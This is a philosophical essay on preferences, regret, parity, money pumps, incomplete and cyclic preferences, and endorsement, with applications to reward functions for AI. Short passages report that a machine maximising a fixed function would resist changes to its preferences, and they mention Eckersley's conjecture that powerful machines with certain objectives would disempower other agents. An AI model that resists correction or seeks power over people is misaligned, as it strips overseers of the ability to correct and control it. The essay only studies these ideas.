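Williams anticipated part of Foot's objection. He considers the suggestion that a man who causes pain while acting for the best is distressed simply because pain is distressing, whatever he thinks about right and wrong. Williams finds this unrealistic even in the case of pain, and it can't explain regret over a broken promise, which upsets the man only because he thinks promises matter. People also tend to disown the guilt about the belongings once they think it over, whereas Williams calls regret over the promise a "reassuring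 sign" that someone takes promises seriously. Foot's example therefore shows that we should check such feelings before trusting them, but not that they are all mistaken.

The woman regrets losing the leg because it was good to have, so her regret presupposes a value that the benefit of the operation outweighed. She had a reason to refuse, though not a good enough one. If Conee's position is right, she did nothing wrong, but it doesn't follow that wanting to keep the leg was a bias, which is the only point in dispute with Armstrong.

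Later critics of moral dilemmas also allow for this. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) allows that a person might owe an apology without having done the wrong thing. Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, grants that people who act rightly can feel distress at what they did, and that this distress seems rational. Williams later called one such feeling agent-regret. Sussman (2014) places it between remorse, in which a person recognises a wrong and is moved to repair it, and the regret that any bystander could feel. Only the person who acted can properly feel agent-regret, but feeling it doesn't imply that she was at fault.

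### Two careers and $1,000

So far, one value has outweighed another. In some conflicts neither side seems to win. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, imagines someone choosing between careers as a corporate lawyer and as a philosopher. Suppose Ruth has this choice. Law would pay better, philosophy would interest her more, and after long thought she judges that neither career is better overall. Then the law firm offers another $1,000. This makes the law career slightly better than before, but it hardly settles the matter. Chang calls the reasoning that follows the small-improvement argument:

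1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. Law with the extra $1,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra $1,000 is still not better than philosophy.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, any improvement to law would make it better than philosophy.
5. So the two original careers are not equally good.

Many philosophers conclude that such careers can't be compared. Chang thinks that they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". She starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, who may be neither equally creative nor one more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative. If one small change can't make two artists incomparable, then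 Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is vague, in which case the argument may be no better than a proof that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap.

A reward function can represent neither parity nor incomparability, so that dispute makes no difference here. Let L be the score for law, P the score for philosophy and L+ the score for law with the extra $1,000. L+ must be larger than L. If P is larger than L, the function ranks philosophy above law, and if L is larger than P, it ranks law above philosophy. If they are equal, L+ is larger than P, so the function ranks law with the extra $1,000 above philosophy. Two numbers can be related only in these three ways, and Ruth's judgments rule out all of them.

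A designer might try to fix this by ignoring small differences. Suppose one career counts as better only if it scores at least 5 points more, and that L and P score 100 and L+ scores 101. Then neither law career is better than philosophy, as Ruth thinks. But the extra money no longer makes L+ better than L, because that difference is also too small to count. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that replacing each number with a range of values is also incompatible with parity.

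*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) applies this to machines that learn a reward function from people's choices. If someone picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, the machine infers that she finds the pie at least as tasty, and that she would also pick pie with whipped cream over sorbet. Both inferences are wrong if the pie and the sorbet are on a par.

Allowing for noisy choices doesn't solve the problem. Goodman mentions the common assumption that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. Under this assumption, two options that Ruth chooses equally often must have equal utilities. If she is evenly split between philosophy and either version of the law career, all three have the same utility, and the model predicts that when she chooses between the two law careers, she will turn down a free $1,000 half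 the time.

The obvious objection to Chang is that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and Ruth just doesn't know it. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea, where all that matters is which tastes better to Ruth. She has tasted both, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. This is convincing for drinks but less so for careers, where people often misjudge what would suit them. For such cases, Chang imagines a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither is more talented. The committee has evidence for its conclusion, but it could still have missed a small difference in talent.

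In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh points out that the argument's fourth step assumes transitivity. One could instead insist that the careers are equally good and deny that improving law must make it better than philosophy. Raleigh cites an experimental study by Messerli and Reuter (2016) suggesting that most people would violate transitivity in cases like this. This is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to show that preferences are incomplete, but it doesn't help the designer of a reward function, which needs preferences to be both transitive and complete. To keep the function, the designer has to say that Ruth's judgments are confused or ill-informed.

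Suppose the designer ignores all this and gives law 7 and philosophy 6.9. If Ruth becomes a philosopher, she departs from the function and so has a bias in the relative sense. But she has made no mistake by her own standards, because she never thought law was better. According to Goodman, Chang also believes that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, she can create a new reason by committing herself to an option. Ruth's commitment to philosophy would then give her a reason that didn't exist when the designer collected her preferences.

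### Telling a value from a bias

Even if losing doesn't make a preference a bias, some losing preferences are biases, and it would help to have a way to identify them. Suppose Ruth's sister is about to sell the flat she rents to Ruth's friend Anna, and makes Ruth promise to say nothing until the sale is final. Ruth keeps the promise and thinks she was right to, but Anna stops trusting her after finding out. Around the same time, Ruth flies to a wedding despite her fear of flying. Her wish to be open with Anna and her wish to stay off planes have both lost.

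The discussion of remainders suggests three tests:

| Test | Openness with Anna | Fear of flying |
|---|---|---|
| Does it count again when circumstances change? | Yes: once the sale is final, Ruth has every reason to tell Anna what she knew | The fear returns on every flight, however safe |
| Would she be glad to lose it? | No | Yes |
| Does she owe anyone something for overriding it? | Yes: an explanation, and perhaps help finding a new flat | No |

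In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether someone should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that Socrates does not deny that debts matter. The owner's condition overrides the debt, but presumably the debt counts again once he recovers, and the weapon should go back to him. Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes outweighing a reason from cancelling it. If the owner had said "keep it", the debt would have been cancelled, and his recovery would not bring it back.

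But Ruth's fear of flying comes back too, so coming back can't be enough to make a preference a value. It also matters whether the preference responds to what it is supposed to be about. Ruth's wish to be open is stronger when Anna has more at stake, while her fear is just as strong in a safe plane as in a dangerous one. If the fear faded when she learned how few planes crash, it would be closer to ordinary prudence.

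Williams's discussion of aversions gives some support to asking whether a person would be glad to lose a preference. He argues that satisfying a purely negative desire, a desire not to have something, leaves a person no better off than if there had been nothing to avoid. He doubts that this is true of desires in general, since a man with no desires hardly seems to live as well as a man who has many and satisfies them all. Likewise, Ruth would lose nothing if her fear of flying vanished, but her life would be worse if she stopped caring about being open with her friends.

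This test can also mislead. After a week of Anna's silence, Ruth might be delighted not to care what Anna thinks. Williams notes that someone in a moral conflict may even wish he didn't have his moral views, though he doesn't think they are mistaken. Ruth's answer should therefore be based on what she wants on reflection. How much authority reflection has is a further question about endorsement.

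Compensation works best as a test when another person has lost something. If Ruth skips the bacon, she owes nobody an explanation and can compensate only herself, but that doesn't make her liking for bacon a bias. She can also owe compensation without overruling any preference, for example if she accidentally breaks a neighbour's vase. So a debt to Anna is good evidence that Ruth acted against something that matters, but the absence of a debt is weak evidence that a preference is an error.

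By these tests, Ruth's liking for bacon is a value. It affects her choice again whenever the bacon is tastier or her weight matters less to her, and she wants to keep it. None of this depends on which reward function a designer builds for her.

### What a weighted sum can keep

A defender of reward functions can reply that an outweighed value is still in the function. Suppose Ruth's function gives 10 points for keeping her promise to her sister and 6 for keeping Anna's trust. Staying silent scores 10 and telling Anna scores 6. If her sister releases her from the promise, only Anna's trust is at stake, so telling Anna scores higher.

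Making amends can even raise the function's total. Suppose an honest explanation would add 3 points by restoring half of Anna's trust and subtract 1 because the conversation is awkward. Explaining then raises the total from 10 to 12. The function doesn't include regret, but Ruth can still feel it. It is hard to see what else the outweighed value would require of her in this case.

The reward function is an imperfect fit. If Anna will never forgive Ruth, explaining loses a point and gains nothing, although Ruth may feel she owes Anna the explanation anyway. The designer could add points for explanations that are owed, but then the reward for the same conversation depends on what happened earlier. Parity is harder to handle. The function can include separate terms for salary and interesting work, but their sum will still rank one career higher or produce a tie that an extra $1,000 would break.

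A term also needs enough weight to make a difference. The frozen reward function that Armstrong considered still includes short-term pleasure, but after ten days gives it almost no weight. Strictly speaking, the function has only outweighed the pleasure, though in any life Ruth is likely to lead, the effect is practically the same as if it had dropped the pleasure.

Ruth loses nothing if the function drops her fear of flying, provided that it still counts real danger. If the function drops Anna's trust, no change of circumstances will make it count again, and if the function counts it negatively, hurting Anna scores points. If the function has dropped Anna's trust and Ruth spends an evening at Anna's flat explaining herself, her visit is a bias in the relative sense, because it uses up an evening and scores nothing. By the three tests, Ruth is giving a friend what she owes her, and the mistake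 is in the function.

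## The view that contradictory preferences should not be made into one function

If Ruth's visit to Anna counts as a bias only because of the function, one remedy is to do without the function. Several economists, philosophers and AI researchers see no need to resolve her preferences into a single ranking. Their opponents reply that a person or machine without a single ranking will waste money or end up with one anyway.

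### Several functions instead of one

In "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" (1962), the game theorist Robert Aumann studied people who leave some pairs of options unranked. A utility function can still match every preference such a person has, but it also ranks the pairs she left unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this in 2004 by using a set of functions. In their model, a person ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does. If two functions rank a pair in opposite orders, she leaves that pair unranked.

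The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a small example in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell. His numbers fit Ruth's choice between law and philosophy:

| Career | Interest | Pay | 0.4 × interest + 0.6 × pay | 0.6 × interest + 0.4 × pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Law with an extra $1,000 | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Philosophy | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

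Both functions rank law with the extra money above law without it, but one ranks philosophy above both versions of law and the other ranks it below both. No single function could represent this combination of judgments. The set still gives Ruth some guidance, because both functions would rank law above philosophy if law's score for pay rose above 15, and philosophy above law if that score fell below about 6.7.

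This works for gaps in a ranking but not for cycles. If every function scores Ruth's sister above the painting class and the class above the walk, every function also scores her sister above the walk. A set of such functions therefore cannot represent her preference for the walk over her sister.

A designer could replace some of the preferences in the cycle with gaps, leaving those options unranked against each other. Eckersley proves in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that one gap is never enough. If only the walk and her sister were unranked, Ruth's other two preferences would still imply that her sister ranks above the walk. The designer can therefore keep at most one of the three preferences, for example her sister over the class, with the walk unranked against both. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion kept two because it doesn't require transitivity. A single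 function could keep two by reversing the third, while the set of functions keeps fewer of Ruth's preferences but reverses none.

### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley's examples come from population ethics, where attractive principles about total wellbeing, average wellbeing and suffering together imply a cyclic ranking of outcomes. He argues that a machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as one that allocates doctors' time, should not have a complete ranking when every complete ranking violates some principle that people hold strongly. Learning the ranking from people doesn't solve this, because their answers contain the same conflicts. Setting an exchange rate between the principles doesn't solve it either, because a change in circumstances can make one principle dominate the others.

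He also considers a machine that assigns probabilities to rankings. Any complete order of Ruth's three Sundays contradicts at least one of her preferences. If the machine picks an order at random, the chances of contradicting each preference must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of those chances is 1/3 or more. The machine can do no better than to give a 1/3 chance to each of these orders:

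- sister, class, walk
- class, walk, sister
- walk, sister, class

Each of Ruth's preferences then prevails two times in three. This equal treatment may give too little weight to her preference for her sister over the class, which is three times as strong as her preference for the walk over her sister. Eckersley leaves the question of weights to later work.

A machine that leaves some options unranked also needs a way to choose between them. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking harder for a clearly better option, and admits that none is ideal. Asking Ruth makes sense for a decision as important as her career, but it would be tiresome for everyday choices like what to have for breakfast.

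He has another reason, besides accuracy, to accept the inconvenience. He conjectures that powerful machines with certain, open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower other agents, and that machines with uncertain objectives would do so only to agents that threatened a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture.

### Reasons and opportunities

A set of functions still treats Ruth's preferences as the thing to get right. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object to that too. A preference orders two options but leaves out the reasons for the order. Suppose Ruth and Anna both prefer porridge to bacon, Ruth for her weight and Anna because she objects to killing animals. A machine that knows only their preferences can't tell which of them would accept lean turkey bacon.

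Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Ruth first evaluates each breakfast separately for pleasure and for health. She then weighs these values against each other as far as she can, which may leave some breakfasts unranked. Finally, she decides. A reward function represents only the result of the weighing, so using one means assuming that she can always complete it.

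They don't object to reward functions for narrow tasks, where people are usually willing to trade their values against one another. Ruth might let an app score her meals for a week without letting it score her life. They would have assistants with broader tasks aim to meet standards suited to their role, negotiated by the people affected, rather than her preferences. This explains better than a bare ranking why Ruth might choose porridge, but she still has to make the final choice, and her reasons may not favour one breakfast even when she knows them.

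In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of ranking outcomes. A menu that contains everything on another menu and more is at least as good, whatever a person would choose from it. A café that serves bacon and porridge therefore gives Ruth more opportunity than one that serves only porridge, and nobody has to work out which breakfast she truly prefers.

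Sugden's standard sacrifices none of Ruth's preferences, but it can't compare a café that serves only bacon with one that serves only porridge, because neither menu contains the other. It guides whoever writes the menu, but not Ruth or a machine that has to order for her. Ruth may also want fewer options, as when she keeps bacon out of the house. Sugden would answer that a responsible person treats her later choices as her own, even if they depart from her plans. That answer suits Ruth while she endorses both preferences, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to be rid of an appetite.

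### A fee for going in circles

*Choosing Well*, Adler's (2025) review of a book by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, describes a "classical model" in which preferences are rational if and only if they are complete and transitive. The best-known defence of that model is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off even though she wanted to make each one.

Suppose Ruth has a train ticket to her sister's, and a dealer has a place in the painting class and a place on a guided walk.

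1. The dealer offers the walk for her ticket. She prefers the walk to her sister, so she swaps.
2. The dealer offers the class for the walk. She prefers the class, so she swaps again.
3. The dealer offers her the ticket back for the class and $1. She prefers her sister to the class by more than $1 is worth to her, so she pays.

She now has the ticket she started with and $1 less, and the dealer can begin again.

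Ruth could try to escape by refusing ever to give anything up for an option she prefers. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that if she really prefers one option to another, there must be some amount, perhaps tiny, that she would give up for it. This can be an amount of anything she would rather have more of, not just money.

Foresight is a better defence. If Ruth knows all three offers in advance, she can see that if she had the class, she would pay to get rid of it. The second swap would therefore leave her with a visit to her sister minus $1, and she prefers the walk to that. So she takes the walk, stops there and loses nothing.

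Gustafsson grants this and argues that other pumps still work on someone who looks ahead. One of them charges at the start. Ruth has her train ticket and knows that the dealer will make these offers in order:

1. She can pay $1 to keep her ticket and end the dealing.
2. If she refuses, she can swap the ticket for the class, which also ends the dealing.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the ticket for the walk or keep it for nothing.

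She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would choose the walk over her sister. Refusing the offer before it would therefore lead to the walk, and she prefers the class, so she would accept. That makes the first offer a choice between her sister minus $1 and the class, and she pays the $1. She could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer, but she correctly expects that she wouldn't refuse them all.

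Her cycle really can lose her money this way, but how often it would is a separate question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv (2007) that competitive markets eliminate traders who run money pumps. If another dealer will make the same swaps for less, the first can't keep charging her $1. Under Sugden's standard, the loss wouldn't count at all, because meeting the dealer only added to her options.

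The money pump argument also doesn't show which preference Ruth should give up. Dropping any one of the three would protect her, so the argument gives her a reason to want a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show that the preference she drops was a mistake.

### A weaker pump for gaps

Incomplete preferences can also lead to a loss. Suppose Ruth has the law job with the extra $1,000. She swaps it for philosophy, and later swaps philosophy for the law job without the extra $1,000. Each swap is reasonable because she ranks neither option above the other, but together they leave her with the same law job and $1,000 less.

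This is weaker than the money pump for cyclic preferences because her preferences permit both swaps, but she could refuse either one without acting against them. In a cycle, she prefers what she gets at every step, so refusing any offer means acting against a preference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates the problem with John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither outweighs the other. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain where he is to make the sacrifice, and may reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged Isaac's trust in him.

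Two of Gustafsson's other arguments depend on whether this pump succeeds. He uses completeness to argue for transitivity, and both to argue for independence, the principle that people violate in the Allais paradox. If rationality doesn't require completeness, those arguments lose a premise. His case against cyclic preferences comes earlier and doesn't need completeness.

### Filling the gaps for profit

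Wentworth once thought that an agent could keep its gaps safely if it only made trades it strictly preferred. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that he was wrong, because such an agent could do better by filling them. Their example is about two people who share pizzas and can each veto a swap, but the argument works for Ruth's careers. Suppose there are two situations she might find herself in:

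| Situation | Chance | If she refuses the swap | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has law and can swap it for philosophy | 1/2 | Law | Philosophy |
| She has philosophy and can swap it for law with the extra $1,000 | 1/2 | Philosophy | Law with the extra $1,000 |

If she refuses in both situations, she has equal chances of law and philosophy. If she accepts in both, her chance of philosophy is still 1/2, but law comes with an extra $1,000. Accepting both is better by her own standards, although she did not prefer to make either swap.

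The two situations may not be equally likely. If their chances are 20% and 80%, accepting the swap in both would cut Ruth's chance of philosophy from 80% to 20%, which she may not want. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw made in advance. Ruth commits to swapping law for philosophy whenever she can, and the draw commits her, with probability 1/4, to swapping philosophy for law with the extra $1,000. Her chance of philosophy is then 20% from the first situation plus 60% from the second, so it stays at 80%. Her 20% chance of plain law becomes a 20% chance of law with the extra $1,000.

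They conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit to a more complete ranking until its behaviour fits a utility function. They offer the argument as a sketch, which assumes, for instance, that the two people in the pizza example agree on how likely each offer is.

If it works, the result gives reason to doubt that Ruth's gaps would survive in a capable machine acting for her. But it doesn't show that the completed ranking is what she truly wants, because a random draw decided whether law with the extra $1,000 would beat philosophy. If she later felt drawn to the career that lost the draw, she would be biased only in the relative sense.

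Armstrong's related reason for wanting a utility function is that it should stay stable when a machine can modify itself. Kosoy's reasoning for freezing today's function implies that a machine that maximises a function has good reason to keep it. A machine with contradictory preferences might resolve them in a way its designers never considered.

Thornley concedes part of this. A machine that prefers x to y will resist a change that reverses the preference. If it has no preference between x and y, it has no obvious reason to resist a change that makes it prefer x, since it could already choose x without going against its preferences. He hopes that training could give a machine the further aim of keeping these gaps in its preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on that.

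The stability argument is probably the best reason to give a machine one function, and it is also a reason to choose that function carefully. If a designer's function leaves out Anna's trust, a stable machine will keep ignoring it.

### Letting past offers count

Thornley answers the money pump argument against preferential gaps with what he calls the Caprice Rule. Ruth should avoid a series of trades if another available series scores at least as high on each of her functions and higher on at least one. She may choose freely among the remaining series. If she has already traded law plus the extra $1,000 for philosophy, the rule prevents her from then trading philosophy for law without the $1,000.

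It also answers Wentworth and Lorell, at least when Ruth can plan ahead. With equal chances of the two situations, she has four plans, and the set of functions from earlier gives them these average scores:

| Plan | Function that favours pay | Function that favours interest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Accept both swaps | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Always end up in philosophy | 4.0 | 6.0 |
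| Always end up in law | 6.3 | 4.2 |

Refusing both swaps scores lower than accepting both, whichever function is used, so the rule excludes refusing both. Neither function's ranking settles the choice among the other three plans. Ruth gets the improvement that Wentworth and Lorell promised, and she doesn't have to adopt a new preference.

Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades will come. Thornley replied that Ruth can use probabilities, as she did in the table. If she can't foresee the offers at all, she may miss a gain, but she won't know it, so the missed gain gives her no reason to change her preferences. In the one remaining case, a designer or evolution could account for offers the agent can't foresee by giving it complete preferences, but a designer who sees value in gaps in preferences could choose not to.

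Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formally states a choice rule of this kind. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. One worry about such rules is "trammelling", in which an agent's commitments restrict its choices until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. One commenter suspected that Petersen's proposal simply makes this happen at the start.

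Ruth's plans show why that is a fair worry. If she accepts both swaps, she acts as if she ranked law with the extra $1,000 first, philosophy second and law without it last. The other two permitted plans also fit complete rankings, so an observer who watched Ruth follow any of the three would see no gap in her preferences unless the observer also knew that she had been free to choose a different plan.

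The rule has a more disturbing consequence for Abraham. By setting out, he gave up the option of never setting out. Turning back is worse than that, so the rule forbids it and permits only killing his son. A defender of the rule could say that Abraham must have changed his mind on the way. If he now ranks saving Isaac above obeying God, both remaining options are worse than the one he gave up, and the rule no longer favours going on. But if he is still torn, it seems wrong that an option he no longer has should determine what he does. Thornley is concerned with how advanced machines will behave, and takes no position on whether rationality requires people to have complete preferences.

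### Keeping a cycle and living with it

None of this defends cyclic preferences, since a set of functions can't represent a cycle. Andreou defends them, starting from a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to move up. At the top he would have $10 million and be in excruciating pain, and he would much rather be at 0.

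Quinn thought most people resemble this man, because one more bite never makes anyone look fatter but many bites do. Ruth is in the same position with bacon. On any given morning she prefers to eat it, because one plate won't visibly change her figure, but she also prefers a life with little bacon to one with bacon every day. She endorses both preferences, and no single plate changes her figure from one she likes to one she doesn't.

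Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, calls it very misleading to say that the man's mistake is ending up somewhere worse, by his own preferences, than where he started. For every setting in the loop, there is another he prefers, so if that were enough to make a stopping point a mistake, he could not stop anywhere without making one.

Andreou adds that people also judge outcomes by category, such as poor, good or great, and that a rational person doesn't let a series of choices take her into a lower category than she could have reached. Ruth might therefore limit herself to bacon twice a week and keep to it, even though she would still prefer the bacon on the third morning. The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary because the categories have vague edges. Andreou (2023) defends incomplete preferences in a similar way in *Disorderly Preferences*, a chapter of her book.

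On this view, a preference can be perfectly rational even if Ruth shouldn't act on it this morning. Armstrong's argument doesn't allow for this, because it counts anything that pulls a person off course as a bias.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, thinks Ruth can manage without the categories. She needs only the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes option A if she prefers some option B to A and also prefers B to everything she prefers A to. In the dealer example, Ruth prefers visiting her sister to making the same visit and paying $1. The class is the only option she likes less than the visit with the payment, and she also prefers the visit without the payment to the class. So the rule excludes paying, and it permits the visit, the class and the walk.

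Gustafsson finds that the same rule doesn't stop the pump. When the dealer offers the ticket back for $1, Ruth no longer has the option of a free visit, so the rule doesn't exclude the paid one. Thoma's answer works because she applies the rule to every outcome Ruth could have reached over the whole series, including those Ruth has already given up. They therefore disagree about whether lost options should still count, which was also the question for Thornley's rule and Abraham.

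For Ruth's Sundays, letting them count seems reasonable. If she knows that the other person profits from her cycle, she has a good reason to refuse an offer she would otherwise take. But she must then act against one of her preferences. In the version with the charge at the start, she can keep her ticket without paying only by refusing the walk, which she prefers to keeping the ticket. She can take the walk only by turning down the class, which she prefers to the walk, and she can take the class only by turning down a paid visit, which she prefers to the class.

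### What becomes of Ruth's preferences

The replies protect different preferences against different arguments:

| Argument for one function | Reply | What happens to Ruth's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pump for a cycle, without foresight | Look ahead | All three stay, and she takes the walk |
| Pump for a cycle, with foresight | Andreou and Thoma: judge the whole series of choices | All three stay, but she acts against one |
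| Pump for gaps, and the gain from filling them | Thornley and Petersen: avoid any series that is worse on every function | The gaps stay, but her past choices restrict her later ones |
| Stability under self-modification | No settled reply | The gaps may close, because nothing makes a machine keep them |

Even without a single function, Ruth must therefore sacrifice something, because she has one free Sunday and can spend it in only one way. But she avoids permanently ruling against the preference she doesn't act on. If she visits her sister this week, she can still prefer the walk and take it next week without departing from any function.

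Ruth can still make mistakes. Paying the dealer for a ticket she could have kept for free is a mistake by her own standards, and we can see that without a reward function. Thoma explains such mistakes by distinguishing Ruth's overall preferences from her attitudes to particular features, such as company, exercise and money. People usually form their overall preferences from these attitudes, and they can do this badly. If Ruth came to prefer the paid visit to the free one, that preference would misrepresent what she cares about.

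This nearly reverses Armstrong's conclusion. Thoma treats Ruth's liking for good food and her wish to be slim as part of the standard for judging her choices, and thinks the overall ranking is what can be mistaken.

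## Whether endorsement protects a preference from being a bias

It seems odd to list Ruth's liking for good food among her errors if it is part of the standard for judging her choices. Many people would object to Armstrong that a bias is a tendency the person doesn't endorse, so an endorsed preference can't be one. Armstrong's list in *What are biases, anyway?* gives this objection some support, since the obvious difference there between a prejudice and Ruth's taste for bacon is that she wants to keep the taste.

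The objection assumes that endorsing a preference is more than having another preference about it, and that people don't endorse their mistakes. Philosophers have attacked both assumptions.

### Three addicts

The best-known account of endorsement is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt's term for meta-preferences is "second-order desires", which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. He uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

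Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire because he wants to have the craving, but he has no second-order volition because he doesn't want it to make him take the drug. He may arrange things so that he can't get the drug.

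Ruth's endorsement of her taste for bacon could likewise mean two things. She may be glad to have the taste, or she may want it to determine what she eats. She can be glad to have both her preferences without conflict, because having an appetite doesn't require acting on it. But endorsement in that sense doesn't settle what she should eat for breakfast. If she wants each preference to determine what she eats at the same meal, her endorsements conflict as much as the preferences do.

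Frankfurt's main examples are three addicts with the same physical craving:

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants his desire to abstain to be his will, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will.
- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and would try to restore the craving if it faded.
- The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may reason well about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it.

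This seems to be what Armstrong's critics need. All three men have the same craving, but only the unwilling addict falls short of his own standards by giving in to it. Anyone who calls the willing addict's craving a bias has to appeal to a standard other than his second-order volitions, even if he is ruining his life.

### One more contender

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) asked why second-order volitions should have this authority. They are only desires about desires, so adding them to a conflict increases "the number of contenders". The addict who hates his craving could be as indifferent to that hatred as the wanton is to his own craving. Someone could reply that the addict also wants to hate his craving, but the same question arises about that third-order desire.

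Frankfurt anticipated the regress and thought a person could end it without being arbitrary by identifying "decisively" with one of his desires, since that commitment leaves no further question to ask. Watson thinks this is still arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go on asking. Armstrong's formula avoids the regress because a meta-preference changes the weights of other preferences only as much as its own weight allows. But the meta-preference is then a preference that competes with the others and can also change their weights, and the formula doesn't explain why it should have that power.

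Watson instead distinguishes what a person wants from what she values. Her values are the principles and aims that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any good in it. A person can also value something but want it more strongly than she values it.

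Ruth's case is much closer to that mismatch than to the squash player's urge. If she values eating bacon twice a week but hunger drives her to eat it four times, the extra pull of the hunger is a bias by her own standards, and we can identify it without a reward function.

Watson also explains why an appetite can belong among someone's values. People value dining partly because they get hungry, and many would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules nourished them and permanently removed their hunger. He contrasts a man who believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil with a celibate who sees some value in sex but gives it up for a life he thinks better. Only the celibate thinks he is giving up something of value, and Ruth is in the same position when she chooses porridge.

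Some desires can distort a person's values for as long as she feels them, so Watson would want to know whether Ruth still thinks food matters when she isn't hungry. Suppose she does, and she also thinks discipline matters when she isn't looking in the mirror. Then both count as values, and Watson doesn't say which should take priority. He accepts that people can have conflicts they can't resolve, though he suspects that someone whose standpoint is severely split has no standpoint at all.

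### Ordering a desire or casting it out

Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988), an essay first published in 1987. He compares a person who commits himself to a desire with someone checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. A person is wholehearted when he is similarly settled about which desires he stands behind, even if he still feels others.

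The essay also distinguishes two kinds of conflict between desires. Someone may want to go to a concert and to a film on the same evening. If he chooses the concert and finds it sold out, he will happily see the film, because both desires have a place in his order of priorities. Someone may also want to congratulate an acquaintance but feel a spiteful wish to hurt him. If he gets no chance to offer congratulations, he won't treat hurting the man as the next best thing, because he has given the spiteful wish no place in his order of priorities. Frankfurt calls a desire excluded in this way an outlaw.

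Ruth's conflict is like the one between the concert and the film, because she will eat the bacon with pleasure if the café has run out of porridge. A resolution that merely outweighs her liking for bacon treats it much as she does, whereas one that drops the liking treats it as a desire she has rejected, which she hasn't. Frankfurt's account therefore gives a good reason not to call the liking a bias in the error sense, but no reason to think it should prevail this morning.

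Ruth herself could decide wholeheartedly that good food no longer mattered to her. Her remaining appetite for it would then be alien to her in Frankfurt's sense, and she could reasonably call it a bias. But she would have changed her mind rather than discovered a mistake, and her decision might be a poor one. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, without thinking seriously about what is at stake.

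### Spontaneity against discipline

Ruth endorses both of her preferences about breakfast. Suppose she also endorses two ways of living. She wants her long-term plans to govern her appetites, but she doesn't want to become someone who plans every pleasure. Her wish for discipline favors the porridge and her wish for spontaneity favors the bacon, so asking which preference she endorses just leads to another conflict, between her preferences about how to live.

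Frankfurt recognised that second-order desires can conflict. He thought that a person who hasn't settled such a conflict risks having no second-order volition at all, and that a severe conflict "destroys" her as a person because she can only watch it play out. This may describe someone torn between a religious vocation and a marriage, but it exaggerates Ruth's trouble with breakfast. She can live with that trouble for years and remain a recognisable person with firm views about most things.

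The economist Amartya Sen suggested a richer way to describe such attitudes in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He objected that economists used a single ranking for a person's interests, her welfare and her actual choices, even though these can differ. He proposed that people also rank whole rankings. Someone might consider one ranking of her possible actions the most moral, the ranking by her own welfare less moral, and a purely selfish ranking the least moral. We then know both which ranking she thinks is best and which of the others she would rather live by if she can't manage that one.

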